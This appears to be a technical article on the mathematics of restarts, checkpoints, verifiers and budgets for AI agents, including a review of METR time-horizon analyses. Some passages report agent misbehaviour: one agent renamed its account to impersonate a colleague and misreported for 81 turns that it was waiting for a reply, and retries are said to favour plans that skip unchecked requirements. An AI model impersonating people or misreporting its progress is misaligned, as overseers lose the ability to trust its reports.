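Pal and Reuveni proved that no random pattern of restarts can give a shorter mean time than the best fixed timeout. The mean under random restarts is a weighted average of the means for different fixed timeouts, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. In the example with equal chances, the mean is 4.3 hours with random restarts and two hours with the best fixed timeout.

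Another option is to run several fresh copies at once and stop when the first one finishes. In that example, two copies would cut the waiting time from 50.5 hours to about 26, but they would use 51.5 hours of computing between them, so someone who pays by the hour would not save money.

### What a timeout does to the tail

A timeout τ makes the tail fall exponentially, because a job that is still unfinished after n timeouts has failed n independent attempts:

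P(X > nτ) = P(T > τ)ⁿ.

Eliazar and Reuveni (2020), in *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart*, showed that a timeout's effect on the far tail depends on the completion rate, the rate at which an attempt that is still running finishes. The timeout makes the far tail lighter than the original if the average completion rate before the timeout is higher than the rate that very old attempts eventually reach, and heavier if it is lower.

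Every timeout improves both the mean and the tail of the total time if the completion rate falls throughout an attempt, worsens both if the rate rises throughout, and has no effect if the rate is constant. If attempt times have a power tail, the completion rate falls towards zero, so any timeout that lets some attempts finish gives the total time an exponential tail instead.

When the completion rate rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, restarting can move the mean completion time and the chance of a very long delay in opposite directions. In Eliazar and Reuveni's example, a particle drifting towards a target arrives after a third of a time unit on average, and takes more than five units about once in 1.8 million runs. Restarting the particle whenever it hasn't arrived after one unit raises the mean by only about 0.1% but makes those long delays 17 times rarer.

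The opposite conflict appears when one attempt in fifty takes an hour and the rest take 100 hours. Restarting every attempt that hasn't finished after an hour cuts the mean from 98 hours to 50. But 13% of jobs then take more than 100 hours, and nearly 2% take more than 200. Someone with a deadline of 101 hours is better off letting the first attempt run, since it will finish within 100 hours.

### Retries by AI agents

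An agent's retry can resemble either RESTART or REPLACE. If the task is a fixed sequence of required steps, such as converting twelve databases in a given order, a new attempt has to repeat the same steps, which is RESTART. If the task is to find a bug, the first attempt may start rewriting a whole module, while the second finds a one-line correction. That retry is partly REPLACE because the new plan has a different length, even though the task is the same.

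Most tasks probably combine required steps with a part whose length depends on the plan. Suppose the required steps take two hours and the other part takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of one hour. Failures come every 1.5 hours on average and send the agent back to the start. If the agent keeps its plan, the mean completion time is 15.6 hours, with a power-law tail of index 1.5. If it draws a new plan for every attempt, the mean is 8.0 hours and the tail is exponential. New plans don't shorten the required steps, and each additional hour of those steps roughly doubles the mean in both cases.

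A second attempt may also not be independent of the first. The same model with the same instructions may choose the same plan again, and some tasks have no short solution. Suppose half of all tasks always take 100 hours. For the other half, each attempt has an even chance of finding a one-hour solution and otherwise takes 100 hours. Letting every first attempt run takes 75 hours on average, while stopping every attempt after an hour never finishes half of the tasks. The best policy is to stop each of the first five attempts if it hasn't finished after an hour and let the sixth run, which takes 54 hours on average. Each attempt that is unfinished after an hour doubles the odds that the task has no short solution. After six such attempts the odds are 64 to 1, and another restart would add more time than it saves on average.

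Making a new plan for each retry, like REPLACE, favours plans that finish quickly. A plan may be short because it is well designed or because it leaves out a requirement. If the verifier doesn't check that requirement, the retries will look more successful than they are, much as the mean completion time under REPLACE leaves out dropped jobs.

### Costly and damaged checkpoints

Restarting from scratch can also be the better choice when the new attempt has exactly the same length. One such case is a short job with costly checkpoints. A job much shorter than the half-life loses about λL²/2 hours to failures on average, and one checkpoint halfway saves half of that. If saving takes c hours, the checkpoint is worthwhile only if λL²/4 is larger than c, or

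L > 2√(c/λ).

With a half-life of one hour and three-minute saves, jobs shorter than about 32 minutes finish sooner on average without a checkpoint.

The other case is a saved state so damaged that no attempt from it can succeed. Suppose an agent has saved its work three hours into a four-hour job, the half-life is one hour, and a verifier checks the result only at the end. The saved state has a 10% chance of containing a fatal mistake. If it is sound, each attempt at the last hour succeeds half the time. If the agent starts over without checkpoints, every attempt takes the full four hours, because only the final check reveals a failure. One attempt in 16 succeeds, so finishing would take 64 hours on average, and the agent should first try to resume. But each failure makes it more likely that the saved state is damaged. The chance is 18% after one failure, 78% after five and 98% after nine.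 After nine failures, another attempt at the last hour has less than a 1% chance of success, and starting over is the better choice unless an older, sound checkpoint exists.

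## From completion times to success rates within a budget

Most people who start a long job have a limit in mind, such as a deadline, a number of attempts or a sum of money, and want to know how likely the job is to finish within it. For a job of length L and a budget of B working hours, that chance is

R(L, B) = P(X ≤ B).

The success rate R is one minus the probability that the completion time exceeds the budget. Plotting R against task length L for a fixed budget gives a reliability curve. The curves below are calculated, not measured. They assume the same constant hazard for every task, so the half-life h is the only property of the agent they depend on.

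### One attempt or several

If the budget allows one full attempt and no more, the curve is

R = 2^(−L/h).

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed this curve for AI agents, measuring L as the time a human would need for the task. Doubling the length squares the success rate. The curve falls even at very short lengths, so high reliability requires tasks much shorter than h. An attempt succeeds 80% of the time at a length of 0.32h, 90% at 0.15h, and 99% at about h/70.

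Some users need an agent to succeed every time, not just once. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses pass^k for the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed. With a constant hazard, this chance is 2^(−kL/h), the same as the chance of completing a single task k times as long.

Retries work in the other direction, because one success is enough. With k attempts and a perfect verifier,

R = 1 − (1 − 2^(−L/h))ᵏ.

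Setting this probability to one half gives 2^(−L/h) = 1 − 2^(−1/k), which is close to (ln 2)/k when k is large. The task length that succeeds half the time is therefore about h(log₂ k + 0.53). Ten attempts raise it from one half-life to 3.9 half-lives, a hundred to 7.2 and a thousand to 10.5. The gain is proportionally much larger at 99% reliability, where ten attempts raise the length about a hundredfold, from h/70 to 1.4h.

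A budget in hours is not quite the same as a budget in attempts. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, write F(t) for the chance that an attempt succeeds within time t. If a harness stops each attempt at a cutoff c and the budget is B = qc + r, with r shorter than c, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − F(c))^q (1 − F(r)).

For a job of fixed length, F(t) is zero below L and 2^(−L/h) from L onwards. A cutoff of L gives the retry formula, and with a shorter cutoff no attempt can succeed. The remainder r is wasted. For example, a 16-hour budget allows five attempts at a three-hour job, with an hour left over. With a half-life of one hour, the chance that at least one of the five attempts succeeds is 49%.

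### What a larger budget buys

If failures show at once, failed attempts end early and the same hours go further. The time lost under RESTART exceeds x with a chance of about e^(−γx), where γ is about λ2^(−L/h) for long jobs. An even chance of finishing therefore requires

B − L ≈ (ln 2)/γ ≈ h·2^(L/h).

For budgets many half-lives long, the length finished half the time is about

L ≈ h log₂(B/h).

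Doubling the budget adds one half-life. The approximation is accurate to about 2% once the budget reaches eight half-lives.

With evenly spaced checkpoints, the completion time is close to m hours per hour of work, where m is constant. The task length that the agent has a 50% chance of finishing within a budget of B hours is therefore about B/m, so doubling the budget doubles that length. If the half-life is one hour and the agent saves every hour, with saving taking no time, m is 1.44. The table compares restarting with resuming from checkpoints, and also includes RESTART with a single check at the end of each attempt.

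| Budget (hours) | RESTART, check at the end only | RESTART, failures show at once | Hourly checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.9 | 4 | 11 |
| 64 | 4.4 | 6 | 44 |
| 256 | 6.0 | 8 | 177 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | 10 | 710 |

The curves also have different shapes. For a single attempt, success declines gradually from the start. RESTART with a large budget adds a plateau near 100% on the left, then declines about as slowly as a single attempt, so a larger budget moves the curve to the right without making it steeper. With checkpoints, the plateau extends almost to B/m, and then success drops sharply. This drop gets steeper relative to its position as the budget grows, because the random delays of many segments average out.

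| | Length finished 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0.15 | 1 | 3.3 |
| RESTART, 16 hours | 2.7 | 4 | 6.3 |
| RESTART, 1,024 hours | 8.3 | 10 | 12.7 |
| Hourly checkpoints, 16 hours | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Hourly checkpoints, 1,024 hours | 694 | 710 | 726 |

One can also fix the job and vary the budget. Under RESTART nothing can finish before B = L. Between L and 2L the chance is exactly

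R = 2^(−L/h) (1 + λ(B − L)).

The bracket is the average number of attempts that could start early enough if failures kept arriving at their usual rate, and the budget has room for only one success. If an eight-hour job with a half-life of one hour restarts from scratch after each failure, its chance of finishing within 16 hours is 2.6%, and it takes a budget of about 257 hours to raise that chance to 50%. With hourly checkpoints, 16 hours is almost always enough.

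Whether a larger budget or a more reliable agent helps more depends on the recovery rule. Under RESTART with a budget of 1,024 hours, doubling the agent's half-life raises the task length it can finish with 50% probability from 10 hours to 18. Achieving the same increase through budget alone would take about 262,000 hours. With hourly checkpoints and the same starting budget, doubling the half-life raises that length from 710 hours to about 857, while doubling the budget raises it to 1,420.

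For an agent, the cost per unit of work also includes checking. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, consider an agent that checks its work every k steps and redoes the whole segment if the check fails. If each step goes wrong with probability ε and a perfect check costs as much as c steps, the average cost per useful step is

(1 + c/k)(1 − ε)^(−k).

With a 5% error rate per step and checks that each take as much work as four steps, it is best to check every seven steps. Each useful step then takes an average of 2.25 steps' worth of work, so a budget of 1,000 steps' worth covers a task of about 440 steps. A single attempt without checks has about a 50% chance of completing a task of 13 or 14 steps.

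The cost per unit may not stay constant as tasks grow. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tracked agents that kept working in the same run after a failure. Among runs that had failed at least once within their original allowance, a larger budget raised task success from 13.6% to 70.8% on workloads labelled 64K, but only from 5.3% to 27.4% on workloads labelled 1M. Within three further checks, the agents fixed 84.4% of failures on the smaller workloads and 69.6% on the larger ones. A curve with one half-life and one cost per hour does not account for these differences.

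### When success is rare

Far to the right of the cliff, where the budget is much too small, the recovery rule still has a large effect on the success rate. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study this region because it matters for dangerous tasks, where the developer hopes the agent will fail. In their model, an agent has B tries to complete a chain of k milestones, and each try passes a milestone with a small probability p. The agent's chance of completing the chain is about Bpᵏ if each failure sends it back to the start, and about (Bp)ᵏ/k! if it keeps every milestone it has passed.

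Suppose an agent must pass three milestones, with a 1% chance of passing at each try and a budget of 20 tries. It succeeds in about one in 56,000 campaigns under RESTART and one in 1,000 if it keeps its progress. Doubling the budget roughly doubles the chance of success under RESTART, but multiplies it by up to eight if the agent keeps its progress.

When checkpoints divide the chain into segments, a segment of ℓ milestones needs about p^(−ℓ) tries. Once the budget is well above that, the agent almost always completes the segment, so the longer segments determine the overall chance of success.

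The same test results can therefore support very different safety claims. Suppose an evaluator starts an agent ten times at each of four milestones, and the agent fails every time. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, if every failure erases all progress, these results limit the agent's chance of completing the whole task within 169 tries to 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress, the same limit holds for only ten tries. Both figures assume that the agent never does better in deployment than it did from the prepared starting points, which the tests do not check.

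### Why retries need a failure signal

Repeated attempts improve on a single attempt only if someone or something detects the failures. An agent that makes a hundred attempts and cannot tell which are right has to submit one at random, so its chance of success is still 2^(−L/h). Checkpoints do not help either, because the agent does not know when to go back to one.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact curve for a verifier that makes mistakes. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, and let the verifier accept correct results with probability g and wrong ones with probability f. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability a = gp, and accepted at all with probability s = gp + f(1 − p). After k attempts, the chance of submitting a correct result is

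(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᵏ).

This never exceeds a/s, however many attempts the agent makes. If the verifier accepts right and wrong results equally often, a/s equals p, the single-attempt rate.

The ceiling falls as tasks get longer, because p = 2^(−L/h) shrinks while f does not. For a verifier that accepts every correct result, it reaches one half at

L = h log₂(1 + 1/f).

With a false acceptance rate of 1%, the agent cannot get tasks longer than 6.7 half-lives right more than half the time, whatever its budget.

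Checking each segment raises this limit but does not remove it, because some faulty segments still get saved. If a share q of saved segments is faulty, the chance that none of the n segments is faulty is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls exponentially with task length, as in a single attempt, but with a longer half-life. For segments one half-life long, q is f/(1 + f). The table gives the longest task that an agent with a one-hour half-life can get right half the time with an unlimited budget.

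| Share of failures that the verifier misses | RESTART | Hourly checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 hours | 693 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 6.7 hours | 70 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 3.5 hours | 7.3 hours |
| 1 in 2 | 1.6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| All | 1 hour | 1 hour |

More frequent checkpoints could raise the 70 hours to at most 100, because missed failures still arrive at a hundredth of the original rate. A second check would cut the miss rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 if it were independent of the first, but checks rarely are. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges.

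A verifier that lets wrong results through can also make further attempts harmful. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) assigned a penalty to each wrong answer that passed the tests, and found that the net benefit of more attempts soon stopped growing and then fell. This happens because easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a passing result is more likely to be wrong.

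Agreement between attempts can replace a separate verifier. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), a system of language models solved a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move the system drew answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

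1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With a 1% error rate, an unchecked chain has less than a 50% chance of getting through 69 moves. A lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of four gives a 99% chance.

Voting works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. This condition is plausible for a single move, but much less so for the final result of a task ten half-lives long, where only one attempt in 1,024 is right. In one of Iyengar's examples, the small, older model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 98% of mathematics problems after many tries, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%. Zhao and colleagues construct tasks in which nothing later shows that a step was wrong. They prove that an agent without a correctness signal, such as one that relies on voting alone, needs a number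 of samples per step that grows with the logarithm of the task's length. A perfect check after each step removes that growth.

Agents often have the information they need to notice an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the faulty state. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind the error.

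These figures leave out runs in which agents caught a mistake and went on to succeed. A language model did the annotation, and no person checked the individual records. Even so, the study gives a reason to doubt that adding checkpoints would be enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule for stopping, and restoring the earlier state would have brought it back.

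### Irreversible failures

Some failures are obvious but can't be undone by returning to a checkpoint, such as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file or sends a payment to the wrong account. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of retries and rollback, limits its method to tools whose state the harness can restore.

The limits in the table above also apply if a share f of failures is irreversible, because a job succeeds only if it can recover from every failure before it finishes. The calculation is the same whether an error goes unnoticed or a file is lost. If one failure in a hundred is irreversible, the longest job with a 50% chance of success is 6.7 half-lives under RESTART and 70 half-lives with hourly checkpoints. If some failures are irreversible and others go unnoticed, f is the sum of the two shares.

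Wang and colleagues use a step-by-step model to illustrate the effect of recovery. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up. At each later step, the error has a 5% chance of becoming an irreversible failure, and the agent has a probability r of repairing it. Without repair, about one run in ten avoids irreversible failure for 100 steps, compared with about six in ten when r is 25%. Over long runs, repair at that rate lengthens the half-life from about 23 steps to 150, but the share of runs that avoid irreversible failure still falls exponentially because some errors become permanent before the agent repairs them.

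A retry can itself cause irreversible harm. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation is lost, the payment may still have gone through, and a retry would then pay twice. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In another test, duplicates fell from 28% of episodes to 4% when each request carried a unique key that let the receiving system recognise repeats. Such a key makes the retry safe, so the failure no longer counts towards the irreversible share.

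### Human time, running time, steps and money

In the formulas, L, h and B must all be in the same unit, but in practice they often are not. Ord's half-life is in human time, while the budget may be a deadline in the agent's running time, a limit on the number of steps in the harness, or the amount of money a customer pays.

If an agent works v times as fast as a human, B running hours are worth vB hours on the human clock. With a half-life of one human hour and a 16-hour budget, an agent working at human speed under RESTART can finish tasks of 4 human hours half the time, while an agent ten times as fast can finish tasks of about 7.3 human hours half the time. With checkpoints after every human hour of work, these lengths are 11 and 111 human hours. Greater speed therefore has the same effect as a larger budget, because it adds a few half-lives to the task length under RESTART and multiplies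 the length with checkpoints.

The conversion from human time to steps differs from task to task. *Beyond pass@1* records a task's human time separately from the number of steps in a correct solution, because the two may differ substantially. A person might need a day to rename variables in 500 files, while an agent can do it with one short program.

Logs of past runs are a poor guide to task length because they record how long a run lasted, not how much work the task required. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can make a twenty-operation task take eighty operations. Using eighty as the task's length would overestimate the length of task the agent can handle by a factor of four. A run that crashes at its fifth step makes a long task look short.

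In one run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, and most of those actions resulted from the first mistakes. Because mistakes can lengthen a run in this way, a plot of success against the length of such runs would partly show the effect of errors on length.

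The cost of a task can grow faster than its number of steps, because a language model keeps nothing between calls and the harness sends the accumulated context again at every step. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) calculates the price of a call from four token counts: input that the provider has already cached, new input written to the cache, other new input, and output. If each step adds b tokens and the harness always sends the full history, n steps need a total of bn(n + 1)/2 input tokens. For 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, the total is about five million.

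Checkpoints can reduce token use even if nothing fails. If the agent starts each of ten segments with an empty context, the same hundred steps need 550,000 tokens, plus whatever summary each segment requires. On chains of sixteen mathematics problems, Zhao and colleagues found that sending the full history took 35,124 input tokens per chain, while sending only what each step needed took 3,217, including the tokens used for checking. Cached input is cheaper, which narrows the gap. On a 64-step chain, sending the full history took 7.1 times as much input, but only 1.7 times as much after allowing for caching.

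When the full history accounts for most of the bill, doubling the money spent on a single run makes it only about 1.4 times as long. An attempt that fails halfway has used about a quarter of the input of a complete one, so a budget in money covers more failed attempts than a budget in hours would, provided that they fail early and the harness detects the failure.

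## Whether an agent's failure rate is constant, and why it matters for retries

The reliability curves for a given budget assume that an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task and the same on every task. Researchers have debated this assumption since 2025, nearly all using the same public data, which several explanations fit about equally well. These explanations predict similar success rates for a first attempt at tasks of moderate length, but very different results from further attempts.

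### How METR measures horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, gives AI agents software tasks and compares the results with the time that skilled people need for the same tasks. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues. For each agent they fitted a curve to the success rate,

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the slope. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. It looks like a falling S when the time axis is logarithmic.

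Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Progress has since sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks.

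According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human time for most tasks is the geometric mean of the times hired professionals took when they succeeded. Such measurements are scarce for long tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that it had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its collection that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Random errors in the human times also tend to make the curve flatter than it should be, because they put some easy tasks among the long ones and some hard tasks among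 the short ones.

### From a constant hazard to a falling one

In his 2025 essay, Ord noted that a constant hazard rate fits METR's data roughly as well as the log-logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. It also has a simple explanation: a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

The fit was not perfect. With a constant hazard, the length that an agent completes 80% of the time should be 0.32 of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about 0.25, and across models Kwa and colleagues found it to be roughly a fifth. The people who attempted the tasks departed much further from a constant hazard. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at twelve. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would predict 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, which seems to be a slip, and which understates the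 gap.)

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to the same data. With h again as the 50% horizon, one can write it as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

The hazard is constant if the shape parameter κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people.

Ord accepted this result in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because every model had a shape parameter significantly below 1. The better fit alone wasn't enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The shape had also changed little over the years, while the overall level of the hazard had dropped a great deal.

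The table compares the curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.7 | Log-logistic, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 87% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 32% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1 in 256 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 9 |
| 16 hours | 1 in 65,536 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 17 |

The curves are close together where most of the data lie and far apart at both ends. An agent with a constant hazard would complete 52-second tasks 99% of the time. Under the log-logistic curve, the task length for 99% reliability is 36 seconds, and under the Weibull curve it is eight or nine seconds. For the curves fitted to METR's data, Ord reports a 20-fold difference between the Weibull and log-logistic figures. The log-logistic curve fits slightly better overall, but he concludes that the data cannot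 show which is right at 99%.

### Why differences between tasks look like a falling hazard

A horizon curve averages over many different tasks, and the average can have a falling hazard even if no single task does. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half have a half-life of twenty minutes. The agent completes 53% of one-hour tasks, 44% of two-hour tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks. A constant hazard that gave 53% at one hour would give 28% at two hours and 8% at four. The agent's hazard on each task is constant, but the curve flattens because, beyond the first hour or so, nearly all the successes come from the tasks with the ten-hour half-life.

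Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to the 2025 essay. The effect also weakens the argument that changed his mind. All the models attempted tasks from the same collection, so if the tasks differ in difficulty per hour, every model's curve should flatten similarly. One would then expect the shape parameter to be consistently below 1 and to change little as models improve.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turned the warning into a theorem. In Zhao's model, the chance that an attempt succeeds at a task of length t is

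p = exp(−Z (t/s)^k).

Z is the difficulty of the particular task, s is a fixed unit of time, and k describes how the hazard changes within a task. The hazard falls with progress if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Z can have any distribution, as long as the distribution is the same for short and long tasks.

Zhao proved that this model can produce a log-logistic curve of slope β if and only if k is at least β. Likewise, it can produce a Weibull curve of shape κ if and only if k is at least κ. Mixing tasks of different difficulty can make the overall curve flatter than the curves of the individual tasks but never steeper, so the observed slope sets only a lower limit on k. For example, a Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant but different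 hazards and fitted a Weibull curve to the results, the fitted shape was 0.53.

More data of the same kind would not help, since the theorem applies to a horizon curve measured without any error.

### What repeated runs add

Two attempts at the same task share its difficulty, so their agreement contains information that the horizon curve lacks. In Zhao's model, the chance that two independent attempts at one task both succeed is

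p² = exp(−2Z (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z (2^(1/k) t/s)^k).

Two successes at a task of length t are therefore exactly as likely as one success at an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. This remains true after averaging over all tasks, because the distribution of Z doesn't depend on length. If hazards are constant, the curve for two successes is the ordinary horizon curve with every length halved. If k is 2, the lengths are divided by only 1.41. In the extreme case where an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, the two curves coincide. The distance between the curves thus gives an estimate of 1/k.

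In METR's data, repeated runs by the same agent on the same task usually have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of these sets of runs were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. If each run succeeded independently with the chance given by the fitted horizon curve, about 60% of the sets would be unanimous. Even that share is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent.

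Tasks near an agent's horizon are more informative, since the curve gives each attempt roughly even odds. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes always solved about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. The table shows the results expected under different explanations for six runs at a task exactly as long as the horizon, when the horizon curve has a slope of 1.

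| | All six succeed | All six fail | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks equally hard | 2% | 2% | 97% |
| Tasks differ, constant hazards (k = 1) | 14% | 14% | 71% |
| Tasks differ more, k = 2 | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| GPT-5, approximately | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If tasks of this length were equally hard, runs of the same task would rarely all succeed or all fail. Giving each task its own constant hazard still predicts too few of these unanimous results. The agreement between runs therefore suggests that k is above 1, meaning that the hazard rises rather than falls.

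### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public releases of individual runs. The older release has 170 tasks and the newer has 228, with 155 in common, and together they contain more than 60,000 runs. Zhao used only tasks that a model had attempted at least twice, and only models with at least 60 such tasks. For each model, Zhao fitted a log-logistic curve to single successes, measured how far the curve for double successes was shifted, and calculated a 95% interval by resampling whole families of related tasks.

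A value of 1/k above 1 would mean a falling hazard. No model had an interval entirely above 1 in either release, in any of the main variants of the analysis. Zhao counts this as a failure to find a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence that the hazard does not fall.

Runs launched together can fail together, for instance when the test infrastructure breaks down, which would exaggerate the agreement between them. Zhao therefore also ran a comparison using only runs from different batches, at least an hour apart. In the older release, all five frontier models, defined as those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, had intervals entirely below one, with estimates of 1/k between 0.24 and 0.43. In the newer release, only five of the ten frontier models had enough runs in different batches, and three of those five had intervals below one.

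In the newer release, the results depend heavily on whether the human times were measured or estimated. When Zhao used only tasks with measured times, none of the ten frontier models had an interval entirely below one. Across all eligible models, the median estimate of 1/k was 0.66 with every task included, 0.78 with measured times only, and 0.98 with estimated times only. Zhao could not identify the reason.

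The results also depend on several assumptions that the data cannot check:

- Harder kinds of tasks are no more common among long tasks than among short ones.
- The horizon curve is log-logistic.
- Runs of one task are independent, at least between batches, and METR's decisions to repeat or exclude runs did not depend on their outcomes.
- A long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer.

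Correlation between runs would have to be strong to overturn the frontier results. In the newer release, a remaining correlation of 0.26 to 0.65, depending on the model, would raise the estimate of 1/k to one. Pooled over all models, the extra correlation within batches was close to zero, with an upper limit of 0.09. But Zhao found in simulations that this check would usually miss a true correlation of 0.1. For the older release, the check was too imprecise to rule out a problem.

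Merlet Echavarría, cited by Zhao, reached a similar answer from the same data by estimating the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four attempts. If hazards are constant, this length is a quarter of the ordinary horizon, whether or not tasks differ. Merlet Echavarría found that it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 or 2.4, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6.

The meaning of a high k depends on the assumption about long and short tasks. If the assumption holds, a high k means that agents become more likely to fail as they get further into a task, perhaps because errors compound. If it doesn't, k reflects only how fast difficulty grows from one task to another, and human time may be a loose measure of difficulty for an AI.

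An agent's failure rate may not be constant on METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task from the results of 26 AI models, and found that difficulty hardly rises from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks. If the failure rate per human minute were constant and the half-life were ten minutes, success would drop from 87% to 13% over that range. So METR's 30-minute tasks cannot be much like fifteen 2-minute tasks in a row. METR also chooses tasks that people cannot easily split into independent pieces, and wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task.

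### What the explanations imply for restarts

The reason the horizon curve has its shape matters only when an agent retries a task. The calculation is easiest for a slope of 1, which is close to the fitted slopes of many frontier models (about 0.6 to 1.1 in Zhao's estimates).

Suppose every task has a constant hazard λ, but λ differs from task to task and has an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Averaging over tasks gives

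∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) h e^(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h),

which is the log-logistic curve of slope 1. For tasks exactly as long as the horizon, the chance of success p = e^(−λh) is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For tasks of length t, it is distributed like u^(t/h), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. The share of tasks that remain unsolved after n restarts is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − u^(t/h))ⁿ du ≈ Γ(1 + h/t) / n^(h/t).

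This is the integral that gave the power tail for restarted jobs of varying length, with difficulty in place of length. At t = h it equals 1/(n + 1), so after ten attempts one task in 11 is still unsolved. If every attempt had an independent one-half chance of success, only one task in 1,024 would be unsolved.

The table extends this to other lengths and explanations. In the first results column, all tasks have the same constant hazard. The other three columns have identical horizon curves of slope 1. In the second column, the hazard falls during every attempt, and all tasks of the same length are equally hard.

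| Unsolved after ten restarts | Same constant hazard | Falling hazard, tasks equally hard | Constant hazards that differ | Tasks differ more, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task a quarter of the horizon | 1 in 96 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,001 | 9% |
| Task as long as the horizon | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% | 30% |
| Twice the horizon | 6% | 2% | 27% | 48% |
| Eight times the horizon | 96% | 31% | 70% | 80% |

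For short tasks, allowing for differences in difficulty makes restarts look far worse than assuming a single constant hazard does. If an agent completes 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and those tasks are equally hard, it will almost never fail the same task ten times in a row. With k at 2, an agent that fails a task on the first attempt also fails the next nine attempts nearly half the time. For tasks much longer than the horizon, allowing for differences in difficulty makes restarts look better, because a few long tasks are easy.

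If k is 2, the share of tasks left unsolved falls slowly with more attempts, roughly as 1/√(ln n), where n is the number of attempts. For tasks whose length equals the horizon, it drops from 30% after ten attempts to about 23% after a hundred and 20% after a thousand. Since k = 2 also comes closest to GPT-5's pattern of results, a power law in n may be too optimistic.

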